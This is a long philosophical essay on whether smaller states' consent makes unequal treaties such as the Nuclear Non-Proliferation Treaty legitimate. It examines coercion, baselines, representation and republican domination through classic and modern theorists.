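# Does Smaller States' Consent Legitimate an Unequal Treaty?

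## The claim that consent justifies unequal treaty terms

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly all the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons while five states keep theirs. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It is the best-known two-tier treaty, one that gives different classes of parties different rights and duties.

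The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that test; every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. Article II forbids all other parties to make or receive such weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that no material is diverted from peaceful uses to weapons. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in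 good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No article grants the five a right to their weapons, but the ban in Article II does not apply to them.

Many non-nuclear states think the NPT's unequal terms are unfair. *Nuclear Collisions* (Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues) quotes the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, who calls the asymmetry of obligations "a legitimate grievance of those within the treaty", and Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, who sees the inequality between nuclear haves and have-nots as the regime's most fundamental problem. The obvious reply is that these states chose to join, and a government that disliked the terms could have stayed out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. If this reply is sound, the drafters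 of any two-tier treaty could use it, including those now proposing agreements on advanced AI.

### How a state consents

States usually consent to a treaty in stages. Delegates negotiate a text and a representative signs it, but for most multilateral treaties a signatory declares itself bound only by ratifying, after whatever procedure its constitution requires. A state that did not sign in time can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The United States signed the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, but never ratified it. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, uses that case to show that a state has many chances to refuse the same treaty.

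A state may also try to join a treaty on its own terms by making a reservation, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a unilateral statement by which a state purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions as they apply to itself. Cuba made one to the Vienna Convention itself, refusing the article on settling disputes because it would let one party take another to court without the other's agreement. But a reservation must not be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, which limits its use in two-tier treaties. A state could hardly join the NPT while reserving the right to build a bomb, so it has to accept the treaty's central inequality or stay out.

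International law relies on consent because it has no legislature. Besson's *Consenting to International Law* traces the idea to the private-law analogies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when jurists commonly pictured treaties as contracts and states as the persons who made them. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave the idea its classic form between the world wars. Its *Wimbledon* judgment (1923) described the right to enter into international engagements as an attribute of sovereignty, and *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927) held that the rules binding states come from their own free will. The idea was still current in 1996, when the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons recorded some states' argument that sovereignty and consent are "the very basis of international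 law" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*).

International law rests only partly on consent. Customary law binds states that never agreed to it, including states that did not exist when the custom formed, and no state can opt out of the prohibitions on genocide and torture. But treaty obligations do depend almost entirely on consent, since a treaty creates none for a state that has not consented to it.

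The case for the rule is moral as well as practical. If no state can be bound without agreeing, no group of powerful states can legislate for the rest, and each government remains the judge of what serves its own citizens. Besson has argued elsewhere that consent gives small and weak states a way to resist domination by large ones. Pavel doubts this because, on her account, if every state can refuse any rule, strong states can refuse the courts and common rules that would protect weak ones. However, she is questioning whether consent keeps states independent, and she expressly leaves aside whether it makes international law legitimate.

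### Three things consent might do

People who say that a state "consented" to a treaty may draw different conclusions from that. The most modest is that the treaty is legally valid, so it binds under the law of treaties whatever its moral standing. Hardly anyone disputes this of the NPT. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. When it closed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded the parties that their legal obligations remained, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Dhanapala's grievance is compatible with this, since he was speaking of states inside the treaty, whose duties under it are not in doubt.

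A more ambitious conclusion is that the parties have a moral duty to comply. An arrangement is legitimate in this moral sense if the way it was made or is run gives it a moral claim on those it binds, whether or not they like its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from a descriptive sense, in which a rule is legitimate to the extent that states accept it and comply with it. The treaty's 191 parties are good evidence of descriptive legitimacy. Their acceptance does not settle the moral question, since states may accept a rule out of habit, fear or the lack of a better alternative. Agreement also does not always create even a provisional duty. For example, a treaty in which two governments agreed to commit human rights abuses would not morally bind either of them.

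The most ambitious conclusion is that consent makes the unequal terms themselves just, or at least free of domination. Domination here means being subject to someone else's power to interfere in your choices, without controlling that power, even if it is never used. A tenant whose landlord can evict at whim has to watch the landlord's mood, even if the landlord is kind. This conclusion about the terms does not follow from the other two. Someone who borrows at a ruinous rate may be legally and morally obliged to repay the money and still have a fair complaint against the lender for charging that rate. Similarly, a non-nuclear-weapon state might be bound in law and in conscience to keep its promise under Article II while the division into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states remained unjust.

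Scholars disagree about how much consent can justify. Besson reports that most recent writers no longer treat it as the test of legal validity or the ground of legitimacy, though they still give it a role. Matthew Lister, whom Pavel discusses as a defender of the older view, holds that consent is the best justification for the authority of international courts, at least outside the few rules that bind every state whether or not it consents. Neither position settles whether unequal terms are fair, because a court can have the authority to apply a treaty even if its terms are unfair.

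### Unequal terms, pressure and unequal effects

Lawyers and historians call a treaty unequal when its terms markedly favour one side, which has often used superior power to obtain them. Whether the terms are unequal is a separate question from how they were obtained. The NPT's amendment rule, for example, is plainly unequal. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state. Each of the five therefore has a veto for as long as it remains in the treaty, while any other party can block an amendment alone only if it sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. The rule would be just as unequal if every state had joined enthusiastically.

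The *Wimbledon* case is itself an example of terms obtained by pressure. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany for refusing a steamship passage through the Kiel Canal in March 1921. Germany's duty to keep the canal open came from the Treaty of Versailles, which it had signed in 1919 under an Allied threat to resume the war. So when the court wrote its well-known sentence about treaty-making as an attribute of sovereignty, it was answering a defeated state's objection to a term the victors had dictated.

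A treaty can also give every party the same rights and still have unequal effects. Any member of the World Trade Organization may bring a complaint against another member. Pavel points out that richer states bring more complaints, because they have the money and lawyers, and are also more likely to impose countermeasures that make the losing side comply.

An appeal to consent faces a different problem in each case. When the treaty's text is unequal, the state could see what it was accepting, and the question is whether knowing acceptance is enough to justify the terms. When the state was pressured, it is doubtful whether it accepted freely. When the treaty's effects are unequal, it may be unclear whether the state accepted the inequality at all, since it agreed to a rule and may not have foreseen the rule's effects.

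### The argument from consent

Put as strongly as its defenders would want, the argument runs:

1. The state agreed to the treaty, unequal terms included.
2. Its agreement was voluntary.
3. The government that agreed could speak for its people.
4. A party that voluntarily agrees to terms has no complaint afterwards that they are unequal.
5. So neither the state nor its people has a complaint about the inequality.

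The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to give up a premise, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

The evidence for Premise 1 includes ratifications and accessions, which are public documents, but what a state agreed to can be harder to establish. Miller and colleagues describe two readings of the NPT. On the reading common among Western specialists, the treaty exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and everything else in it is secondary. Many non-nuclear-weapon states read it as a bargain in which they gave up weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would disarm. If that is what they agreed to, their ratifications show consent only to an inequality that was supposed to end. The dispute continues. The first draft of an outcome document for the 2026 conference contained the principle that extending the treaty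 indefinitely does not imply possessing the weapons indefinitely, but the line was gone by the fourth version. The extension raises a related problem. A state that ratified in 1970 accepted a treaty for twenty-five years and a rule that a majority would then decide how long it should continue. In 1995 the parties made it indefinite. Consent to a procedure is still consent, but it is weaker than consent to the result. The relevant evidence is in treaty texts, negotiating records and what parties have said since.

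Whether agreement was voluntary, as premise 2 requires, depends on both the standard for voluntariness and the facts. Moral theories of coercion offer standards, and treaty law has its own in Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which concerns the threat or use of force. The facts come from diplomatic history, case studies of trade and investment treaties, and bargaining models, which estimate what a state would have got by refusing. A ratification by itself shows only that joining looked better to that government than staying out, not how bad staying out would have been or who was responsible for that.

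Premise 3 deserves more attention than it gets. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister represents the state by virtue of office, without having to produce special authority and regardless of how that person came to power. Without some such rule, any treaty could later be challenged over the credentials of whoever signed it. The moral question is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many governments lack the consent of their own subjects, and some do them grave injustice. Pavel treats states as agents of their citizens and values a state's freedom to decide for what it does for them. On that view, a dictator's signature is weak evidence that the people have waived anything. She does not infer that other states may ignore the sovereignty of undemocratic countries, because respecting it keeps open the possibility that their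 citizens will one day govern themselves. But a reason to leave such a country alone hardly justifies holding its people to whatever the dictator accepted.

Even a democracy's consent can be inadequate. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that when joining a legal regime would significantly reduce a constitutional democracy's self-government, there is a strong presumption in favour of public deliberation and popular choice, in addition to ordinary ratification. Whether these took place has to be checked country by country, using constitutions, parliamentary records and referendums.

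Premise 4 is a moral claim about how agreeing to terms affects a later complaint about them, so treaty history cannot establish it. The claim is appealing because, with ordinary contracts, we often answer complaints by saying that the person knew the terms. Cases like the ruinous loan cast doubt on it, since the borrower knew the terms and still seems to have a complaint.

Even if the consent argument fails, the NPT could still be legitimate, because it might have a moral claim on its parties for other reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate over those whom its directives help to act better on the reasons that already apply to them. A treaty that kept states out of ruinous arms races might pass that test regardless of who had signed it. Raz's test also allows the same law to have authority over some states and not others, which could suit a two-tier treaty.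 But the test could excuse a poor country from burdens too heavy for it as easily as it could exempt a powerful country.

Whether a state can leave a treaty affects how long its consent can help justify the terms. A state with a legal right to leave can be said to go on agreeing for as long as it stays, but only if it can use that right in practice. A government that expects sanctions or an attack if it leaves may stay without agreeing. The NPT requires a departing state to notify the Security Council and explain its reasons, and the Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. Members of Iran's parliament were debating departure in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The UN Charter, which gives those five states their vetoes, has no exit clause. On the usual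 reading, the organisation can expel a member but a member cannot resign, so a state that joined in 1945 cannot withdraw the consent it gave then.

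## Moral arguments on when pressure makes consent invalid

The argument from consent depends on the state having agreed voluntarily. Almost every government that signs a treaty is under pressure from an enemy, an ally, a shortage or an election, and few people think that all such pressure invalidates consent. The difficulty is distinguishing pressure that invalidates a promise from pressure that only explains why it was made.

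### Hobbes, Locke and Hume

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes holds that fear does not cancel a promise. If a captive promises an enemy a ransom in return for his life, the exchange is a valid contract wherever no government forbids it. Hobbes applies the same rule to states. A weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear "is bound to keep it", though he may return to war if some new and just cause of fear arises. Hobbes argues that the original fear cannot excuse the prince from keeping the treaty because it did not stop him from agreeing to it.

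The doctrine has two limits that matter for treaties. Nobody can give up the right to resist an attack on his life, so a promise not to defend oneself is void. An agreement is also void if both sides are to perform later, no common power stands over them, and one side comes to suspect, reasonably and after agreeing, that the other will not perform. A victor who has already stopped fighting is therefore better placed to hold the weaker prince to his word than one who has only promised to perform later.

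John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) takes the opposite view in its chapter on conquest, arguing that promises extorted by force without right "bind not at all". A robber who breaks into a house and makes the owner seal a deed to his estate at knifepoint gets no title to it, and neither does an unjust conqueror, even if he is a king. Locke's reason is that a wrongdoer must give back what he takes. Someone who takes a horse by force must return it, and someone who extorts a promise must release the victim from it. If he does not, the victim may release himself. The victim is not bound just because he spoke the words, as a robber gains no right to a purse just because the victim handed it over.

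The phrase "without right" matters because Locke thinks a conqueror with a just cause may demand reparation from those who fought him, though not at the expense of their children or of countrymen who took no part. On his reasoning, whether Germany's signature at Versailles bound it would depend on whether the Allies had the right to resume the war and to make the demands they did.

Hobbes and Locke agree that princes have no common superior. Hobbes concludes that no law forbids the extortion, so the contract is valid, but Locke holds that natural law already gives people rights against one another, and that breaking that law cannot create an obligation under it. Anyone who thinks states have some rights against each other before they sign any treaty will find it hard to accept Hobbes's position in full. Locke also points out that those who say a conquered people submitted by consent have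 conceded that its consent was needed, so they can hardly refuse to discuss how the conqueror got it. The same applies to a government that answers complaints about a treaty by pointing to the signatures.

David Hume's essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) adds a case in which nobody makes a threat. Locke and others had argued that a person consents to a government by staying in the country. Hume answered that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. In Hume's view, the man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard.

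The passenger has signed nothing, so the example counts most strongly against inferring consent from continued membership, as with states that cannot resign from the United Nations. Suppose instead that the captain wakes the man and asks him to sign on as crew. If the captain will throw him overboard for refusing, the case is like that of Locke's robber. If the captain would feed him and land him at the next port either way, his signature has some moral force. Much of the modern literature is about cases between these two, such as a captain who truthfully says that there is no spare food for people who do not work.

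### Threats, offers and the baseline

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) began the modern discussion. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
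4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make it less likely that P will bring that thing about.

Coercing a state into a treaty here means using a threat to keep it from refusing to sign. An invasion that simply seizes a province does not fit this definition, and neither does an ultimatum that the smaller state defies.

As they stand, the conditions do not separate threats from ordinary trade. A robber says he will shoot unless the victim hands over her purse, and a salesman says there will be no holiday unless the customer pays. Both attach an unwelcome result to refusal. The difference lies in the baseline with which that result is compared. People can normally keep their purses without being shot, so the robber's proposal would leave the victim worse off than the baseline and is a threat. People do not normally get free holidays, so the customer who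 refuses is no worse off than before, and the salesman has made an offer.

But "normally" can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical baseline and the moral baseline. Nozick imagines a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a particular thing. The slave stands to gain compared with the statistical baseline, but compared with the moral baseline, the owner is threatening to wrong him. Nozick's rule is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, on which he is not beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

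Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies on the moral baseline instead, and sets two tests that must both be met. First, the proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights. Second, the recipient must have no reasonable alternative to giving in. A threat to trample a woman's flowers is wrongful, but she could reasonably refuse to sign away her house to prevent it. A factory may have no reasonable alternative to its only supplier, but the supplier does no wrong by retiring.

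Critics object that Wertheimer's account makes coercion wrong by definition. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even if the order is justified. Joel Feinberg therefore considered only how harmful the recipient finds the alternatives and how much pressure they create. But on that approach a sufficiently tempting offer is also coercive, and Kiener notes that defenders of morally neutral accounts often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. Wertheimer's account is more useful for treaties because the question there is whether coercion invalidates consent, even if the officer's order is coercive in some other sense.

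In "Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation" (1993), Margaret Gilbert rejects an assumption that most of these writers share, arguing that coerced agreements are still agreements and still create obligations. She sees an agreement as a joint decision that commits the parties to a plan neither can cancel alone. Someone can make such a commitment with a gun to his head, just as he can make an ordinary decision that way. He then owes the other party performance because the two are jointly committed. But this obligation does not settle what he morally ought to do, and he may have excellent moral reasons to break the agreement. Her view fits the way governments treat a bad peace, since they would not need to denounce the treaty if there were none. Her view also implies that the agreement is less useful to the stronger party, because proving that a promise exists no longer proves that the other side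 ought, all things considered, to keep it.

### A small state and its fuel

Suppose a small state gets most of its electricity from two reactors and buys the fuel and technical help from one large state. The large state has drafted a treaty that lets it keep enriching uranium but bars its customers from doing so. Its ambassador tells the small state to sign or lose access to fuel and technology, and the small state signs.

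Suppose the supply contract has six years left to run and the small state has paid all its bills. The small state both expects the fuel and has a right to it, so on Nozick's account the ambassador has made a threat whether the baseline is what the small state expects or what it is entitled to. The proposal also counts as a threat under Wertheimer's first test. His second test depends on whether the small state had a reasonable alternative. If another supplier could have delivered compatible fuel within a few months at a somewhat higher price, it had one, and its signature binds. The signature does not bind if refusing would have left the country without electricity. Locke wrote about force rather than breach of contract, but his reasoning extends fairly easily to this case, because the large state would be acquiring one right by threatening to violate another.

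Now suppose the contract has expired. The large state has always renewed it before but never promised to do so again. The ambassador says the same thing, and the blackout would be just as severe. Yet a state that may stop selling may generally also set the terms on which it will continue, so Wertheimer's first test is not met and the signature binds. This is hard bargaining, which means using a better outside option (what one gets if there is no deal) to win favourable terms without force or fraud.

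Nozick's rule, more strangely, counts the proposal as a threat. The statistical baseline, on which the fuel arrives as usual, differs from the moral one, on which nobody owes it, and the rule uses whichever baseline the small state prefers, which is the one with fuel. That cannot be right in general, since any regular customer could then claim an entitlement to whatever they usually buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for Michael Gorr, who would always let the recipient's preferences set the baseline. Customers would prefer free electricity, but a company that cuts off people who do not pay is not coercing them.

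The change in entitlement would make no difference to Hobbes. The small state is bound either way, because it wanted the fuel and no common power forbade the bargain. Someone persuaded by Hume's ship example would consider only the alternative to signing, and would say that a signature given to avoid a blackout shows little about whether the small state accepted the arrangement, whoever had a right to the fuel. Gilbert would find an agreement in both cases. Whether the small state could justifiably break it would be a separate moral question, and breaking it would be easier to justify if the contract was still running.

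Entitlements are easy to establish when a contract sets them out, but often the parties disagree about them. Suppose a small state belongs to the NPT, and a large state will not sell it nuclear technology unless it also accepts a stricter agreement. Whether this is a threat depends on what the small state's Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy includes. If it is only a right not to be hindered, refusing to sell violates nothing, and the large state is bargaining. If it is a right to be helped, the refusal would leave the small state worse off than it ought to be, and the large state is making a threat. Two honest observers could agree on every fact about the negotiation, including how desperate the small state was, and still disagree about whether it was coerced, because they disagree about what rich states owe poor ones.

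Van Rooyen (2019), in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, discusses the 2017 letter that began Britain's departure from the European Union. In it, Theresa May asked for a partnership covering both trade and security, and warned that weakening cooperation would be a costly mistake. Some readers took this as a threat to end security cooperation if there was no trade deal. To judge it, van Rooyen says, one would have to know whether Britain had a moral duty to cooperate on Europe's defence, and why that duty fell on Britain in particular. Someone who thinks all legal rights come from consent could not settle the matter by appealing to those rights, because the validity of consent is itself in question.

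Entitlement may not be the only thing that matters. According to Kiener, some defenders of the moral baseline also condemn proposals that improperly connect a permissible act with a demand. Reporting a crime is permissible, but threatening to report it unless the criminal enrols in a medical trial is a kind of blackmail. One could say the same of a large state that is free to stop selling fuel and threatens to do so unless it gets a military base. Selling the fuel only if the buyer promises not to make bombs with it looks much less like blackmail, because the condition concerns what the buyer does with the fuel.

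### Third parties and bare circumstances

When a treaty has many parties, the pressure may come from only one of them. A large state might wrongfully threaten a small one into joining a disarmament treaty, and the small state's neighbours, unaware of the threat, might give up weapons of their own because it has joined. The small state would have a complaint against the large one, but it is much less clear that it may break its promise to its neighbours. In American contract law, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) allows the victim of a third party's threats to escape a contract unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threats, and has given something of value or materially relied on the deal. If the same rule applied to treaties, the small state would owe its neighbours the promise not to arm but owe nothing to the state that threatened it. The coercer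 would still benefit, since no country can be disarmed towards only some parties, though it could hardly complain if the small state broke the treaty.

A third party's threat may also be unrelated to the treaty. A small state might accept hard terms from a protector because a hostile neighbour has massed troops on its border. The protector neither made nor arranged that threat, so for the small state's promise to the protector, the troops are more like a natural hazard than a form of coercion.

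Theorists usually distinguish duress, the condition of someone under a wrongful threat, from necessity, the condition of someone whom events have left without a good alternative. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce, not circumstances. But circumstances might still make an agreement involuntary. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, whom van Rooyen discusses, imagines a woman in a desert city who is free to leave but stays because she knows she would die if she left. She does not stay voluntarily. Another woman lives behind walls she cannot pass but has everything she could want, and she stays voluntarily although she is unfree. By Olsaretti's test, a starving worker who takes the only job available acts no more voluntarily than a man who gives his wallet to a thief.

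Van Rooyen replies that the worker's agreement binds more convincingly than the victim's because of how the thief behaved. He is right about the difference, but it does not show that the worker chose freely. It may show only that an employer who has done nothing wrong can rely on a promise the worker had little choice but to make. For treaties, that would mean that necessity alone does not release the small state, but that its signature is weak evidence that it approved of the terms.

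There is also a practical reason to treat duress and necessity differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the standard by which we judge victims of coercion can affect whether coercion benefits the coercer, whereas the weather does not respond to incentives. Large states have less to gain from extortion if extorted treaties do not bind. Voiding treaties made during a drought would not prevent droughts, and it would leave fewer states willing to sell grain on credit.

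Sometimes, though, the stronger party has created the necessity. David Zimmerman describes an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for a bare living. If the employer has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because he thinks it should be compared with what the islander could have done without that interference. The same reasoning would apply to the expired fuel contract if the large state had earlier pressed every other supplier not to sell.

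Van Rooyen has some sympathy for the broader claim that strong states built the international system that keeps others weak. But he thinks the causal link is very hard to prove, and adds that most of the individuals responsible are dead or out of office. If that last point worked, it would also release the weaker states from their treaties, since most of the officials who signed for them are dead or out of office too. Nobody thinks that this alone releases them. A state that remains bound by its former officials' promises also remains answerable for their conduct.

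Some writers think that unequal bargaining power is enough to invalidate consent, whatever caused the inequality. Joan McGregor holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker depends on it, it can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil, and it takes advantage of this position. On her view, the ambassador coerces the small state even after the contract has expired. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane say that a weak state's consent to the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary, given how much it would lose by staying out. Thomas Christiano, who thinks consent should count only within a fair system of negotiation, explains that bargaining power is unequal when one state can credibly threaten to walk away and the other cannot. Van Rooyen answers that these writers confuse freedom with fairness, since someone can freely accept an unfair deal. That seems right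 about the expired contract, where the small state's real grievance is about the terms. It is less convincing where refusal would mean a blackout, because the state can then also object to having no alternative.

### Whether a government can consent for its people

Philosophers designed these accounts for individual people, but a threat against a state is a threat to harm its inhabitants, and somebody else, usually a minister, decides whether to give in. This can make a state easier to coerce than a person. A brave individual may reasonably choose to suffer rather than sign, but a minister who let the hospitals lose power for the sake of national honour would be risking other people's lives. The same threat may therefore leave a government with no reasonable alternative when it would have left an individual with one. A state can also be harder to coerce than a person, since a minister with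 a private generator may be willing to put up with a national blackout.

Theories of coercion help little when a ruler is bribed rather than threatened. If the ambassador offers the small state's dictator a palace and he gladly signs away enrichment, the people have lost something without being asked. *Contractualism in the Law of Treaties* (Dajani, 2012) lists harm to third parties among the usual reasons domestic law limits freedom of contract. Those third parties include people whom a party to the agreement only ostensibly represents, and the dictator's subjects fit that description. Locke argues similarly that a people gives its governors no power to do injustice, so only those who took part in an unjust war or consented to it are guilty of it.

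Van Rooyen concludes that state consent makes international law legitimate only if the individuals in the state have authorised it, arguably through democratic deliberation. Craven, in *The Ends of Consent*, sees a historical shift in the same direction, from the idea of a sovereign keeping his promises to a popular, perhaps democratic, idea of self-rule. He also argues that the formalities of consent help produce the authority they are supposed to demonstrate, as when a junta looks more like a government because it has signed treaties.

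Refusing to recognise any agreement made by a dictatorship would also hurt its subjects, because the government could not buy fuel or make peace on their behalf. A more defensible rule would hold the country to agreements that any government acting for its people would have had good reason to make. But such agreements would then bind because they serve the people, and hardly at all because the dictator consented.

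Even a representative government may not know what it is signing. Some poor countries send a single delegate to a major negotiation, or share one, while rich countries send large teams with technical experts. Libya argued that its 1955 treaty with France should be read in Libya's favour because its negotiators had less experience than the French. Van Rooyen, however, thinks a state has enough information if the text is accurate and nobody has deceived it, and that a government without the resources to understand the text would be irresponsible to sign it.

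That is fair if the government can wait. Van Rooyen accepts that it may not be able to, and says that its consent is then defective because it is not fully voluntary. But two defects that are minor separately may be serious together. A delegate who has a week to read four hundred pages and faces a deadline after which fuel supplies stop might have coped with either problem alone. Some treaties also set up a body that will add obligations later, and even an expert delegate could not have known what that body would decide.

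A treaty also binds people who were not yet born when it was signed. Locke says that a father has no power over his child's liberty and so cannot forfeit it. Even a just conqueror's absolute power over the men he defeated therefore ends when they die. If a conqueror forced people under a government, their descendants may throw it off until they have one they willingly choose. Applying this strictly to treaties would make them nearly useless, because nobody would settle a border with a state whose promise lapsed as its voters died. Later generations also inherit a treaty's benefits, such as neighbours without nuclear weapons. Locke's own remedy is fresh consent, given in conditions of real choice. Later generations have some chance of that if the treaty comes up for renewal or their state can leave without serious harm. Otherwise, the treaty's defenders are relying on the consent of an earlier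 generation, most of whom have died.

### What weak states would lose

Small states would suffer most if everyone believed that their agreements with great powers are never voluntary, and this is the best argument against that view. Judge Richard Posner argued that if people in desperate circumstances could always escape their private contracts, few others would make contracts with them, and van Rooyen applies this argument to treaties. A large state may have to build a plant to supply a small one with fuel for twenty years, and it will do so only if it can rely on the small state's promises. If the small state could cancel because it was weak when it signed, the supplier would want cash in advance or would not sell at all. This would most hurt states that have little to offer besides a binding promise.

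This argument is convincing against the view that inequality alone invalidates consent. It does not count against Wertheimer's view that an agreement between unequal states binds unless the stronger made a wrongful threat. Domestic law shows that there is room between the extremes, since it protects weaker parties while still letting poor people make contracts. Dajani observes that every system of contract law has some rules that the parties cannot waive, and one standard reason for them is that differences in power and knowledge make agreements less voluntary and less fair.

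The reply may even extend to extorted agreements. If the captive in Hobbes's example cannot bind himself to pay a ransom, his enemy has less reason to let him live, and a weaker prince who cannot make a binding peace may have to fight to the end. A victim already under threat wants the power to bind himself, though before the threat he would rather everyone knew that he lacked it, since they would then have less reason to threaten him. Which rule protects weak states better depends on whether knowing that an extorted promise is worthless would deter strong ones. It probably would not deter armies already in the field. A government has more reason to care if it is considering a peacetime fuel cut-off to get a treaty that it needs the other side to keep for decades.

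Posner also judges each agreement separately. The small state that gave up enrichment to keep its reactors running will depend even more on its supplier when the next contract expires, so it will be less able to refuse. Each agreement may be better for the state than no agreement, yet the series may leave it worse off than if it had held out at the start.

A state whose consent was invalid may still have a duty to do what the treaty requires. Van Rooyen thinks Germany did not validly consent at Versailles but was still morally obliged to comply because of the treaty's terms. Similarly, a small state coerced into renouncing nuclear weapons might have good reasons to keep the renunciation, such as its neighbours' safety, even though its signature would not give it a reason to do so.

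## Moral arguments on whether valid consent removes domination or unfairness

Now suppose the small state in the fuel example was under no pressure. A second supplier was available, its parliament debated the treaty for a year, and a clear majority voted to sign. The treaty lets the large state enrich uranium and bars its customers from doing so. It has no end date, and it lets the large state suspend deliveries to any customer it suspects of cheating. On Wertheimer's test the signature binds, because nobody made a wrongful threat and the small state had a reasonable alternative. Ten years later, its citizens could still be right to object that they live at the large state's mercy, or that the large state got these terms only because it had less to lose if there was no deal.

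### Power that nobody uses

The objection about living at another's mercy comes from republican political philosophy, named after the Roman republic. The Romans contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who depended on a master's will no matter how much the master allowed. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) builds a general account of domination on this contrast.

He starts from interference, which means removing one of another agent's options, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The large state would interfere with the small state's foreign policy if it stopped the fuel after an unwelcome vote at the United Nations, or added a surcharge for such votes. An agent that can interfere more or less at will dominates the other even if it never interferes, just as a kind landlord dominates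 a tenant he could evict at whim.

In earlier work on international institutions, Pettit distinguished interference from two less visible kinds of control. A powerful state may watch a weaker one, ready to step in, but never need to because the weaker state happens to do what it wants. It may also intimidate the weaker state, which realises it is being watched and changes its conduct to avoid trouble. If the large state in the example has never suspended a delivery, that may be because it does not care how its customers vote, because they have happened to vote as it likes, or because they have learned not to annoy it. On Pettit's account, it dominates them in all three cases, so a historian could not rule out domination by finding no suspensions. The customers need not even know about the large state's power, but the large state must, because an agent that does not know it can interfere cannot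 choose to.

Not all domination is a serious wrong. Pettit objects most strongly to power over what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This protection usually comes from law, but sometimes from social norms. For a government, the comparable choices might include whom to ally with and how to supply electricity. Pettit accepts, however, that the domination of a group matters only through its effect on the individuals in it. A hospital's dependence on an ambassador's goodwill therefore matters far more than a minister's discomfort in front of that ambassador.

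Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit is answering, thinks this account makes domination inescapable. Any group of people could band together against someone, so on his reading everyone is always dominated by countless groups. This would be a serious problem in international relations, where some coalition could overpower almost any state. Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent's ability to interfere from the mere possibility that such an agent will one day exist. The small state's neighbours might form a hostile alliance next year, and it has reason to worry about that in proportion to how likely it is. The large state can already suspend deliveries, and the small state has reason to object to that even if it is sure that nothing will happen. Separate agents dominate as a group only if each knows that the others would back it, as when a stranger walks into a café full of hostile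 racists. By that reasoning, the five permanent members of the Security Council do not together dominate a state that one of them would reliably protect with its veto, though that state may be at its protector's mercy.

### The contract into slavery

People often agree to interference and are no worse off for it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines giving a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and having the friend agree to return it only with a day's notice. If Pettit asks for the key tonight, the friend interferes by refusing. But the friend does not dominate him, because Pettit set up the arrangement and can end it with a day's notice.

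A contract into slavery, by contrast, can leave a person dominated even when his consent is valid. A man with savings, a trade and all the information he needs might sell himself to a kind master for a sum that will set up his children for life. Nobody forces or deceives him. But afterwards, what he eats, where he lives and whether he sees his children depend on what the master wants. His consent gave him control over whether to enter the arrangement, but not over what happens in it. Choosing freely does not reduce the master's power, because that choice is what gave the master the power.

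Locke also denied that anyone could enslave himself by contract, but his reason was that a person does not have absolute power over his own life and so cannot give it away. The republican objection would apply even if the contract were valid, so it is relevant to a treaty that no state was forced to sign.

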